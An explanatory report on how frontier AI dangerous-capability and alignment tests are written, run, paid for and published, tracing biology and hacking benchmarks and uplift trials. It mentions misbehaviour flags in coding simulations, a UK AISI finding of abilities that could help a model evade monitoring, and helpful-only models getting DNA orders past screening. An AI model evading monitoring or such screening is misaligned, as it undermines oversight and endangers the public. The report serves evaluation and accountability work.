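# Who writes and runs the safety and dangerous-capability tests of AI models

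## What these tests are and the separate jobs behind each result

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and so do a small number of nonprofits, security companies and government institutes. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act on its own in ways nobody asked for. Developers publish some of the results with the model, along with a verdict on how dangerous it is. Newspapers and legislators then repeat the verdict in one line, saying that the model can or cannot help with a bioweapon. Often one organisation wrote the test, another ran it and a third is named in the news story, so the word "independent" may describe only one of them.

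For some widely cited tests, outsiders wrote the questions and the company marked its own model's answers. Only the second half of the usual complaint applies to these tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, made that complaint in a keynote covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

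### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-6 Astra was one when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. By 17 November, OpenAI had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version, so a claim about "frontier models" needs a date.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, whatever it is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI therefore called Astra both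 more dangerous at hacking and better behaved than Sol. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things, and a headline that reports only one will mislead readers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can apply to many models. Biosecurity claims rely most on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. Benchmarks are quick to run. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, gives a few days for automated tests and several weeks for the most thorough work, in which experts probe the model by hand. The institute also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, since people don't normally use models by giving them exam questions.

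An uplift trial comes closer to real use. It is a controlled experiment that compares people who do a task with AI help to people who do it without. For example, one group of novices might attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with a chatbot while another has only a search engine. OpenAI rated Astra's biological abilities largely on question sets, but added that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

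Models usually refuse dangerous requests, which makes it hard to measure what they know. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, to show the worst case. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the helpful-only version usually found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial screening program, while the version with safeguards refused the task outright. The method it found was already known and would be awkward to use in practice.

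Developers publish two kinds of document that link test scores to decisions. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and the developer's safety decisions. OpenAI has amended one example, the Astra card, several times since publication, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capability levels trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, for instance, separates help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company placed the model at CB-1 and released it with the biological safeguards it had already put on two earlier models.

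### Five jobs

Every published score involves five jobs: writing the test, running it, supplying the model, paying for the work and deciding what to publish. One organisation can do all five, and developers often do. When several organisations share the jobs, each can influence the result in a different way.

Whoever writes a test decides what counts as dangerous knowledge and as a right answer. Whoever runs it chooses the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals, and any of these choices can change a score by several points. Before a release, only the developer can supply the model, so it also decides which version the tester sees, which filters are switched off, and how long the tester has access. Even a tester that is free to choose its methods can therefore have too little time to use them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports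 that the nonprofit SecureBio had agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, while under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 are often necessary.

Who pays for a test is harder to trace. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it says its public reports disclose which companies paid. The testing company Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan has also introduced 12 safety tests developed jointly with Nvidia, one of the developers whose models it ranks. On those facts, Gray Swan is independent of developers in funding and publishing its assessments, but not in writing those 12 tests.

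The organization that publishes a result usually also draws the conclusion, and its report can include outside evidence that did not decide the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi objects to a case from November 2026. The nonprofit METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic, whose standard in the Opus 5.5 card was a sustained doubling, nonetheless concluded that its new model Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. METR's figure was for a different internal model, which thezvi describes as fairly similar in ability, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic made the decision about the threshold, but a reader who sees both names in one document could easily attribute it to METR.

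### One virology question, from its author to a system card

Designing the Virology Capabilities Test and writing its questions were separate jobs. SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, designed the test. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it the organisation's flagship effort of the year. Virologists who had doctorates, or nearly had them, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and no false ones. Guessing rarely succeeds, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

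SecureBio also gave the test to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that last figure to 31%, treated it as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and adopted it as the threshold above which a model gives cause for concern. SecureBio supplied the data, but OpenAI chose the threshold and could have used the score of the average expert or the best one instead. The human scores are also less precise than they look because, as SecureBio notes in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, experts often answer only a subset of the questions in such tests.

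OpenAI then put the 322 questions to Astra. The model scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a success, which OpenAI reports as a cautious upper bound. Both figures are well above the 31% threshold. The question contributes to one line in the system card, which states that Astra exceeded the threshold. OpenAI based its decision to treat the model as "High" in biology on this result and three other tests, two of which Astra also passed the threshold on. "High" means that the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

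SecureBio ran the same test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. OpenAI published this figure too. The two runs used different scoring rules, but their results can be roughly compared. If refusals account for the whole gap between OpenAI's two figures, Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions in OpenAI's run and answered about 60.2% of the rest correctly. That is about 2.4 points above SecureBio's result, which a different version of the model or different settings could explain.

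| Job | OpenAI's run (55.78%) | SecureBio's run (57.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | SecureBio | SecureBio |
| Running it | OpenAI | SecureBio |
| Supplying the model | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Paying | OpenAI, for its own staff and computing | Not stated beside the result |
| Publishing it in the system card | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Outsiders wrote the test behind both results that put Astra far above the average virologist, but only one of the results came from an independent run. OpenAI ran the other. The distinction matters little for this score because the two runs came within a few points of each other, which is decent evidence that OpenAI did not overstate or understate its model's ability on these questions. The agreement doesn't show that the questions themselves are sound, since a flaw in them would affect both runs equally. Mueller and Donoughe also concede that how benchmark scores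 translate into real-world risk remains an open question.

### Who does the testing

Four kinds of organization share this work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have internal teams that first assess what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are sufficient. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can complement and support this internal process "where appropriate".

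Nonprofits such as SecureBio and METR write tests and run them on unreleased models by agreement with the developer. University researchers do some of the same work and contribute unpublished laboratory data. Commercial testing firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell testing services or tools and publish some findings under their own names. Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments and can draw on knowledge of national security threats that private testers lack.

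The same questions can pass between all four. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers and has a research contract with CAISI. It also belongs to a consortium that will develop tests for the European Commission. SecureBio (2026) lists its virology test among the material it will supply. A future government result could therefore come from the same questions that OpenAI used, and would then add less new evidence than a result from a different organization seems to.

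### How the division of labour began

Outside testing of frontier models started after Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She had worked there for three years and left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop these tests, TIME reported in March 2024. That year she founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. The group first tested whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and using it to run more copies. To avoid missing a latent ability, the testers searched for the best prompts and gave models tools and extra training. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), posted on 17 March, describes the group's work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. As in outside testing today, the developer supplied an unreleased model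 and an outside group ran its own test. ARC Evals became a separate organisation in December 2023 and took the name METR.

Governments became involved that autumn. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for testing AI systems, after which companies would have to report their results to the government. In November the countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which made the developers of the most powerful systems responsible for ensuring their safety through testing. Both documents left much of the testing to the companies. But Britain began building its own testing team that month at its new AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded an institute of the same name within NIST in late 2023. (Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February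 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.) Neither the new institutes nor METR, an older nonprofit, claimed to have worked out how to do the testing. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME a few months after the institutes were founded that "the evals are not ready."

### Questions to ask of any published result

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry department, says a disclosure should let readers judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. Few published results fully meet that standard, but readers can learn most of what matters by asking these questions.

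1. Who wrote the tasks, and who set the pass mark? The names may differ even when the text gives only one.
2. Who ran the test? A phrase such as "developed with" or "in collaboration with" an outside group leaves this open.
3. Which edition of the test did the runner use, and how much of it? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions of the virology test. It leaves out 172 questions that need images and gives a total of 279, where OpenAI and SecureBio count 322. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early variant with slightly different questions. Scores from these reports do not belong in one ranking.
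4. Which version of the model took the test? It may have been an early version, a helpful-only one, or the product the public can use, with its filters on.
5. How did the runner count refusals? Counting them as failures can make a dangerous model look ignorant. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.33% as it stood and 90.00% with refusals counted as successes, and the threshold of 80% lay in between.
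6. What is the score compared with? Of the three reports that *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined, Google's alone gave confidence intervals for the virology test and alone omitted the human scores.
7. Who paid, and could the developer remove anything before publication? SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for redaction and gives them no right to hide unfavourable findings. Other testers may work on other terms.
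8. Who concluded that the model is or is not dangerous, and did the outside testers say so too? In the Astra card, UK AISI reported abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but expressly made no claim about how well monitoring works on it overall.

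## Who wrote the biology and chemistry tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models in biology with both their own questions and other people's. The companies mostly keep their own questions private, including a set that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The tests that several developers use come from outside groups, mainly SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and FutureHouse. A fairly small group of people wrote these shared tests. Nathaniel Li, for example, is a first author of the broadest set, a co-author of the Virology Capabilities Test, and a co-author of a study that gave the virology questions to novices. Two of these tests may therefore agree partly because their authors share assumptions about what is dangerous.

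### Two public question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers biology, hacking and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 institutions on its title page. The project's joint advisers were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. The other leading authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, MIT, SecureBio and Scale AI. Another author, Jimmy Ba, gives his affiliation as xAI, which develops AI models, so WMDP was written mostly, but not entirely, by people outside the companies that develop models.

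Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 hacking and 412 chemistry. Some sources give a total of 3,668 instead. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first outlined how an attacker might proceed, then asked what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The work cost more than $200,000. The acknowledgements list a fellowship for Pan and a training programme that supported two other authors, but no overall funder.

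Models did well on the biology part from the start. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on hacking, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites a range of 60–75% for GPT-4. With so little room left for improvement, a high biology score in 2026 barely distinguishes one frontier model from another. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together.

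The human scores that people compare with models' WMDP scores seem to come from another organisation, the research institute RAND. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* takes its expert figures from three works: the papers that introduced the virology test and LAB-Bench, and a 2025 RAND working paper. The first two papers introduced other tests, so the RAND paper is the likely source for WMDP.

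Jon Laurent and eight colleagues published LAB-Bench in 2024 for FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biologists, to test whether models could do the everyday work of a research laboratory. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading papers and figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. Writing them did not require a theory of bioweapons. Safety teams adopted the set because a model that can help a student fix a failing experiment could also help someone trying to make a bioweapon.

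AI developers borrow ProtocolQA, one part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, especially often. FutureHouse took laboratory protocols, introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI removed the answer options and made its models reply in their own words, which is harder. OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores therefore come from problems FutureHouse wrote and an answer format OpenAI chose.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models score so close to the maximum on several parts of the original LAB-Bench that those parts no longer separate them. Models had also passed the human score on the section about planning DNA cloning, though the paper repeats an earlier warning about how that score was obtained. The replacement test, also called LABBench2, has 1,912 tasks, 125 of them on faulty protocols, and asks mostly for open answers. Accuracy dropped by 26% to 46% from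 the original test, depending on the model. Contracted specialists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote most of the literature questions and all of the protocol questions. Of the paper's 12 authors, 11 now list Edison Scientific, a company, as an affiliation, and only three list FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind LAB-Bench.

BioLP-bench, which also concerns laboratory protocols, has a single author, Ivanov (2024), so a citation should credit Ivanov rather than an institution. Laurent and colleagues place it among the tests that go deeper into one subject than LAB-Bench is meant to.

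Developers outside the United States use the public sets too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose policy names LAB-Bench and the biology part of WMDP as preliminary checks. G42 puts comparisons with experts, and ideally laboratory trials with people, after these checks. That order seems right, because the public tests are cheap to run and models score close to the maximum on them.

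### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio led the writing of the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and eight co-authors published in April 2025. Götting, Pedro Medeiros, Jon Sanders and Seth Donoughe work at SecureBio. Co-authors Li, Long Phan and Hendrycks had written WMDP at the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the questions cover laboratory troubleshooting and leave out explicitly hazardous material.

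In SecureBio's own runs, OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and its successor o3 scored 44%. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September 2026, a gain of about 14 points in less than a year and a half, although that figure leaves out refused questions. Models passed the expert virologists' score of 22.1% early on. Removing the questions that need images barely changes the expert score, which the Beam report gives as 21.1% on the text-only part. Unlike on LAB-Bench, the best models still score well below the maximum on the virology test, partly because its scoring is all-or-nothing.

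Three other question sets often appear beside it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make a downloadable model, describes all three. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with selected pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common methods. World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions on things only a few specialists know, and graders mark the answers against a rubric.

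SecureBio has since moved from questions to tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use software tools to complete tasks on a computer. Five of the six authors work at SecureBio, and the sixth, Alex Kleinman, works at the nonprofit Active Site. In one task the model designs DNA pieces that a laboratory could join together, and in another it programs a robot that moves liquids between tubes. The last task tests whether it could get an order past DNA suppliers' screening. A program checks the results, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds expert.

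Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but their comparison with humans is weaker than this suggests. They hired biologists who could also program, paid them $200 a task and gave them up to five hours for each. Between 9 and 13 people did each task, and their mean scores ranged from 20% to 33%. On the screening task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, so the claim has no support for those three models on that task. The evidence for the robot task is stronger. Two models had perfect scores over ten runs, and in a real laboratory o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote programs that assembled the intended DNA in three experiments out of three. A person passed error messages back to the model until the program ran.

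A newer effort is the *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework*, a series whose first part is subtitled *The task-query architecture*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it in a discussion of open-weight models. People link these benchmarks to the organisation Frontier Design, but its name doesn't appear in that citation. The title page of each part is a better source for who wrote it.

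In system cards, developers often call a test by an older name or the name of one of its parts, so a reader who searches for the official title may not find the test.

| Test | Where its authors worked | Form | Names in developers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, Berkeley, MIT, SecureBio and 16 others | 4,157 questions, four options each | WMDP, WMDP-Bio |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mainly SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 322 questions, select every true statement | VCT, VMQA, Virology Troubleshooting |
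| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Multiple choice | ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, SeqQA, FigQA |
| ABC-Bench | SecureBio, Active Site | Three computer tasks, up to 10 variants each | Fragment Design, Screening Evasion, Liquid Handling Robot |

### What a public set may contain

Li and colleagues wrote WMDP for public use because the developers' tests were private, and researchers outside the companies could not study how to make a model safer without a way to measure the danger. The remedy they had in mind was unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Their method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Other groups need the same questions to check or beat that result. This gave universities and nonprofits a research reason to publish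 their tests, which a developer deciding whether to release its own model does not have.

Because a public test of weapons-making knowledge would itself be dangerous, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind, leads up to it, or is a harmless-looking component of it. Experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers checked the question set against US export controls.

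The team held back 122 biology questions this way and used them to check whether the public questions are a fair stand-in for the sensitive ones. If they are, a model should do about equally well on both sets. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B did, both before and after unlearning. This is the best evidence that WMDP measures what it is meant to, but both models were far from the frontier even in 2024.

Publishing a test's questions makes the test less useful over time, because developers train models on text from the web, and a model that has seen the questions may recall the answers without being able to do the work. People can also look up the answers. In a 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, a few participants found questions online from LAB-Bench and from a general exam called Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench, where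 participants had found few questions, and asked people not to look at the answers.

SecureBio has not released its virology questions, and Liu and colleagues left one of their prompts out of the ABC-Bench paper. Laurent and colleagues published the LABBench2 tasks in full, but some of the tasks draw on unpublished protocols supplied by specialists, so at least the text of those protocols is not on the web for now.

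Withholding a test's questions protects it from leaks and misuse, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found no sample questions in three developers' reports from 2025. One of the tests, used by Anthropic and written by the consultancy Deloitte, had 33 questions on biological weapons, and a reader cannot tell whether they ask for simple facts or for plans. The review recommends including a sample question with the sensitive words blacked out, which would settle this at little risk.

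### A developer's score on a nonprofit's questions

The most common mistake in citing these tests is to credit the test author with a result that the developer produced. For example, OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. A writer could easily but wrongly say that SecureBio, which wrote the test, had found no progress between the two models.

That result came from OpenAI, not SecureBio. OpenAI used an early edition of the test and asked its models to choose one answer per question, whereas SecureBio recommends requiring the full set of true statements. When SecureBio tested o3 and o1 that way, o3 scored nine points higher. The easier format had probably hidden this difference because both models were scoring near the top. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so the fault would lie with whoever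 left out these details.

The format can also spoil comparisons with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on six biology and chemistry measures. The model beats them on three and comes within plausible error on the rest. On virology, though, the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did, according to the comparison's caption. SecureBio supplied Google's questions, but neither organization made the comparison.

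Götting and colleagues wrote and ran the test behind the claim that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A METR researcher repeats the figure in a post that identifies the model as OpenAI's (METR, 2026). A hurried reader might attribute the figure to METR or OpenAI, and would then trust or discount it for the wrong reason.

An accurate citation needs only a few more words: "OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on an early, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test."

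### Trials with people

These scores don't measure whether a person could carry out the model's advice in a laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* notes that GPT-4 scored well on WMDP at a time when several studies found that people using AI had no significant advantage over people using the internet. Most such studies tested only planning on paper. One exception, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues, was a small pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory training in biology attempted a common procedure.

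Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

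The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of those without it (6.6%).

That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With only nine successes in all, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more members reach each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, devised after seeing the results, the team estimates that AI multiplied the success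 rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect looks unlikely for those models and users, but a small one is still possible. The last new model that participants received was Claude Opus 4.1, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra.

The low numbers surprised others too. In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 27% with AI and 12% without.

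Active Site designed and ran the trial. Ten of the 12 authors worked there, one was independent, and one, Luca Righetti, worked at METR. METR published a post about the trial because of Righetti's involvement, but calling it "a METR study" would be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, paid for the trial. The Forum is an industry association, and companies whose models were tested paid part of the cost through it.

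Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff of six developers also helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic staff including Anjali Gopal, who had helped write WMDP while at MIT and SecureBio. The team did, however, register its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Those steps make it hard for funders or authors to choose a convenient result afterwards.

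Some accounts mention a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, co-funded through the Frontier Model Forum. This is the same trial that Hong and colleagues report, so listing the two separately counts its 153 participants twice. Panoplia Laboratories, which MTEC's *Panoplia Laboratories* describes as an American nonprofit, later changed its name to Active Site, as Parry and colleagues and METR both note. The trial's registration papers are still on Panoplia's website.

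A computer-based study from the same month seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is the Scale AI and SecureBio study in which participants came across questions online. It had 57 participants, some of whom worked for up to 13 hours on one problem, and its eight tests included LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench and the virology questions. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often beat the novices using them.

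The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues gave people problems that models answer well, and people passed on much of the models' knowledge. In the laboratory, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and Scale AI's figure of 4.16 comes from work on a screen, while Active Site's 5.2% and 6.6% come from work with cells and pipettes, which is closer to the threat the question sets were written to anticipate.

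## Who wrote the hacking tests

University researchers wrote most of the public tests of whether a model can attack computer systems. These tests were easier to produce than the biology tests. A virology question needs one specialist to write it and another to judge whether it is safe to publish. For a hacking test, researchers can take a puzzle from a past competition, or a software flaw that programmers have already fixed, and have a computer check whether the model succeeded. The tests quickly became outdated, and by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had moved to newer ones, some of which their own staff had written.

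### Puzzles from public competitions

The tasks in the earlier tests come from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams look for a weakness in a small program or website and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Minghao Shao and colleagues at New York University collected 200 of these puzzles in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), most of them at the level of university contests. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wanted harder material for *Cybench* (2024), so they took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions.

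Cybench has 27 authors, all of whom worked at Stanford University. The puzzles came from the organisers of hacking competitions. The Stanford group selected them, wrote a script for each to prove that it could be solved, and divided each into smaller questions so that a model could earn partial credit. The group also built the agent, the software through which a model types commands and reads the results. On the main measure, a model scores 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 for anything else.

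Zhang and colleagues rated each Cybench task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best of eight models solved tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and none solved a harder one without hints. *Section 3*, which summarizes the hacking chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives later scores. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks on a single attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, both solved 100%. By then Cybench was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

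Some of that rise may come from memorized answers. Anyone can download Cybench, whereas UK AISI and OpenAI kept their puzzle sets closed. The Stanford group limited this risk for the 2024 results by choosing recent competitions. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the eight models. Models trained in 2025 or 2026 may have seen the answers to any of the tasks, so a perfect score from one of them is weaker evidence of skill.

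### Known flaws in real software

Competition puzzles are small and designed to be solvable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each one typically involves a single skill, while a real intrusion may chain several flaws together. Other benchmarks therefore use flaws that people had found in working software. CVE-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, has 40 tasks in which a model must exploit known flaws in web applications. BountyBench also has 40 tasks, drawn from 31 software projects, and estimates the effect of AI attackers and defenders in dollars. It is not the work of a separate group from Cybench, since both papers list Andy Zhang first and Percy Liang last and share at least three other authors, according to the BountyBench citation in *MobileCybench* (2026).

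These sets stayed small because people assembled them largely by hand. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automated most of the work and reached 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. All six authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley. They took the flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until something crashes, and has found over 13,000 flaws since 2016. Another research project, ARVO, had already packaged 1,368 of the flaws for reuse. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote programmers' notes into task descriptions and discarded notes that were too vague. People checked 300 of its decisions and found a precision of 96%.

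In the main CyberGym task, a model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The scoring software runs that input on both the old and repaired versions and counts a success only if the old one crashes and the repaired one does not, so no person has to judge the answer. The task only requires reproducing a flaw, which is well short of taking over a computer, so a score of 80% would not mean that Claude hacked 80% of the programs.

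In the first CyberGym tests, Claude Sonnet 4 led with 17.9% when the models answered without extended reasoning. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on. Anthropic later reported 73.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic and the developers of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM all adopted CyberGym for their system cards. Anthropic dropped it from the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, citing saturation. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), a group that includes four of the six original authors, have since built a longer version, *CyberGym-E2E*. In its 920 tasks, a model must find a flaw, demonstrate it and then repair it.

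Meta, which develops the Llama models, wrote another of the public sets, CyberSecEval. Its 2024 edition includes tasks on finding and exploiting flaws in short pieces of code. Anyone can run it, but when Meta reports a CyberSecEval score for one of its own models, Meta has both written and marked the test, whereas the Cybench scores that Anthropic reports come from a test that outsiders wrote.

### Why this was easier than biology

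The Berkeley and Stanford groups mostly avoided the safety vetting that WMDP, which also has questions on hacking, had needed before release. The software flaws in their tests were already public and the puzzles already had published solutions, so releasing the tests gave attackers little new information. The tests were also faster to score than Active Site's laboratory trial, which took weeks, because a computer can automatically rerun a program on a submitted input almost at once.

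The work still required money and some secrecy. Wang and colleagues spent over $40,000 on access to models and used 1,000 hours on specialised chips. Their agents also found 34 previously unknown flaws, which the group reported to the software's maintainers. Running a hacking test built entirely from public material can therefore produce dangerous information, and this becomes more likely as models improve.

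### From finding a flaw to using it

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) test the step after CyberGym in *ExploitGym*. The model receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into a working attack on a sealed-off target. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Zhun Wang, Jingxuan He and Dawn Song also wrote CyberGym, and many of the flaws in ordinary programs come from it.

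Nine of ExploitGym's 16 authors worked at universities or the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The other seven worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the paper ranks. A note on authorship credits the academics with the design and the method. The company staff commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped with some of the runs.

That access matters more than the comments. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take any action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an attack in the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore admitted the researchers to programmes that switch the filters off for approved security work. A university can write such a test without permission, but it can't measure the most capable models unless their developers agree. It also needs a budget, because one attempt by GPT-5.5 at the whole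 set costs about $31,000, at an estimated average of $34.55 a task.

ExploitGym's scoring is less mechanical than CyberGym's. A model must retrieve a secret from the target, and an AI judge must then confirm that the model used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Without the judge's check, the totals would be 226 and 210, so most of the gap between the two models comes from the authors' decision to count only the intended flaw. They chose this rule because models may already know easier ways into old software, but someone worried about attackers might prefer the higher totals.

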